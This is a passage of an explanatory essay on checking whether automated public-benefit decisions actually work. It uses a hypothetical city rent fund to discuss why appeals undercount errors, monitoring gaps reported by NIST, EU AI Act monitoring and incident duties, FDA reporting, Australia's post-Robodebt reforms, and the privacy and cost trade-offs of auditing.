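Mukundan and colleagues propose settling such matters in advance in a document they call a Validity Case. It sets out the claim behind a decision, the evidence for that claim, and what should happen if the evidence fails. The organisation might narrow the system's use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider the decisions that relied on it. The rent fund, for example, would agree before launch to reopen every refusal made since a fault in the income calculation began.

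### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals are much cheaper than audits, and agencies often cite a low number of them as a sign that a system works. But the share of refusals that end in a successful appeal is

e × a × d,

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and d is the share of those appeals that succeed. If 30 of the fund's 300 refusals are wrong, 10% of those tenants appeal, and two-thirds of their appeals succeed, the city will see two successful appeals. That is 0.7% of refusals, although the true error rate is 10%.

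The success rate of appeals is no better an estimate. If five rightly refused tenants also appeal and lose, the success rate is 25% (two of eight appeals), far above 10%. Reviews of Australia's aged care assessments have the same weakness. Appeals also miss grants that are too large, because nobody appeals against them.

Appeals may fall because there are fewer errors or because the refusal letter has become more confusing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, cites research warning that people may not report problems if reporting is too burdensome or they don't know they can. Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. If applicants who use a translated form appeal half as often as others, the city will see successful appeals from them half as often, even if the error rates are equal.

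Appeals are still useful for discovering what kind of fault exists. If one tenant shows that the software recorded double her actual wages, the city can search for everyone else with the same problem. Random audits can then measure how common it is.

### What organisations actually monitor

Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations measure the outcomes of their automated decisions. The NIST report describes the difficulties they face. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

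Many participants lacked the basic parts of a monitoring plan, such as agreed standards, baselines and thresholds for action. One said it was unclear what to do when monitoring found an anomaly. The correct answers needed to judge a system often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. In the rent fund, this would mean watching failed payments because the bank reports them automatically.

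Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. What happens to an individual applicant after a decision doesn't fit clearly into any of them. Large-scale impacts is the closest category, but participants were still asking how to define impact. Their report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions, so it can't show how common these gaps are.

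In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 65% used predictive models, according to *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. These shares may well be higher now, but neither test shows whether patients did better.

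Outsiders often can't tell which Australian government agencies automate decisions. The OAIC, the privacy regulator, searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate them. Only four (17%) disclosed that they did, and none had published a policy on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Nine others referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten didn't mention them.

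The 17% may understate disclosure, because having permission to automate doesn't mean an agency has done so. The review found evidence of use at only six agencies, the four that disclosed it and two others. The share of agencies using automation that disclose it therefore lies between 17% (4 of 23) and 67% (4 of 6). The review covered only public information, so it can't show whether agencies monitor outcomes internally. Even a large agency may not. HMRC, for example, had limited data on how its enquiries affected claimants.

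### What the law requires

| Rule | Applies from | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | how the system operates, and serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | formally 2 August 2026 | performance, and compliance with the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | formally 2 August 2026 | serious incidents |
| US medical device reporting | already in force | deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions |
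| Australia's planned framework | no date yet | not yet settled |

The AI Act has separate duties for providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. These duties cover only high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so software that only follows rules written by people probably isn't covered. The duties might therefore cover the rent fund's predictive model but not its fixed rule, and probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt.

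Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If deployers have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the regulator, and suspend its use. They must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be too short for the rent fund, because the city could delete the record of a decision just as it learned the outcome.

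Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which the provider itself describes. If a provider writes that its model helps prevent evictions, there is a good argument that performance includes whether it actually helps prevent them. Most providers will presumably prefer to write that the model ranks tenants by eviction risk, in which case accurate ranking is enough.

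Article 73 covers outcomes, but only serious incidents such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If a link to the AI system is at least reasonably likely, providers must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. A rise in evictions from 20% to 35% among paid tenants might never lead to a report, because 20 of every 100 would have lost their homes anyway and nobody could identify the additional 15.

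The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. The new dates cover the chapter that contains Article 26, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they keep the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left that date in place.

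But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats them as already applying to AI in certain regulated products. For systems like the rent fund's, December 2027 is a more realistic start date. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and it hadn't finalised its guidance on incident reports when FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

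In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. These rules cover AI that counts as a medical device, but they depend on somebody suspecting the software. If a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis and she dies, her doctors may never consider that the model contributed. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but manufacturers have no general duty to show that patients do better when their devices are used. In September 2025 the agency asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no new duty.

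Australia is still designing its rules for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). It had found 46 legislative provisions that authorise automated decisions, only some of which include safeguards (*Use of automated decision-making by government*). In 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In the meantime, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision, which is a test of legality rather than results.

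On 7 September 2026 an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, let humans override them and strengthen oversight, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards. The bill would carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. One of these, for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, comes closest to requiring evidence on outcomes, because the Commission wanted the body to examine the decisions' impact as well as their technical side.

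### Privacy, cost and delay

Tracking what happens to refused applicants means keeping data on people who got nothing from the city. The city can limit this data by sending the court a list of applicants to match against eviction records. The court then returns only totals, such as "31 of 100 refused applicants evicted", with no figures for groups smaller than ten. The city needs names to reopen decisions, but it can keep them in a separate file that staff may open only after someone finds a fault.

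This doesn't remove the objection entirely. The minimum group size hides results for the smallest groups, whose problems the city is most likely to overlook. Detailed logs can also identify people even without their names. Rao and colleagues note that times and activities may be enough. Some tenants may not apply if they know the city will later check their court records.

Suppose an audit takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour. The fund's 300 audits would then cost $30,000 a year, or 3% of its budget. The same money would pay for about 18 grants of $1,700, which would prevent four or five evictions at a rate of 0.26 per grant. A fund a tenth of the size couldn't afford 300 audits. Ten cities with the same software could each do 39 and combine the results, which would give them the 390 they need to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. But pooling works only for faults the cities share, so a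 badly translated form in one city would not show up in the combined results.

The delay before outcomes are known is the hardest objection to answer. Early indicators help with the rent fund, where the outcome takes six months, but they help less with a school programme whose effect on graduation takes four years, because staff have few chances to check whether an indicator still predicts the outcome. The organisation can limit the harm from a bad model by expanding its use slowly. If the city used a new model for only 10 of its 42 monthly grants, a harmful model would affect 60 tenants before the first six-month results arrived, instead of about 250.

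As with trials, the delay matters more if the software keeps changing. If a supplier replaces an agent's language model every three months, six-month results will always be out of date. Running stored applications through the old and new versions will show the city which decisions differ, but not how landlords and tenants respond to the new agent's emails. The city could insist on keeping one version for a year, but might then have to go without improvements and security fixes.
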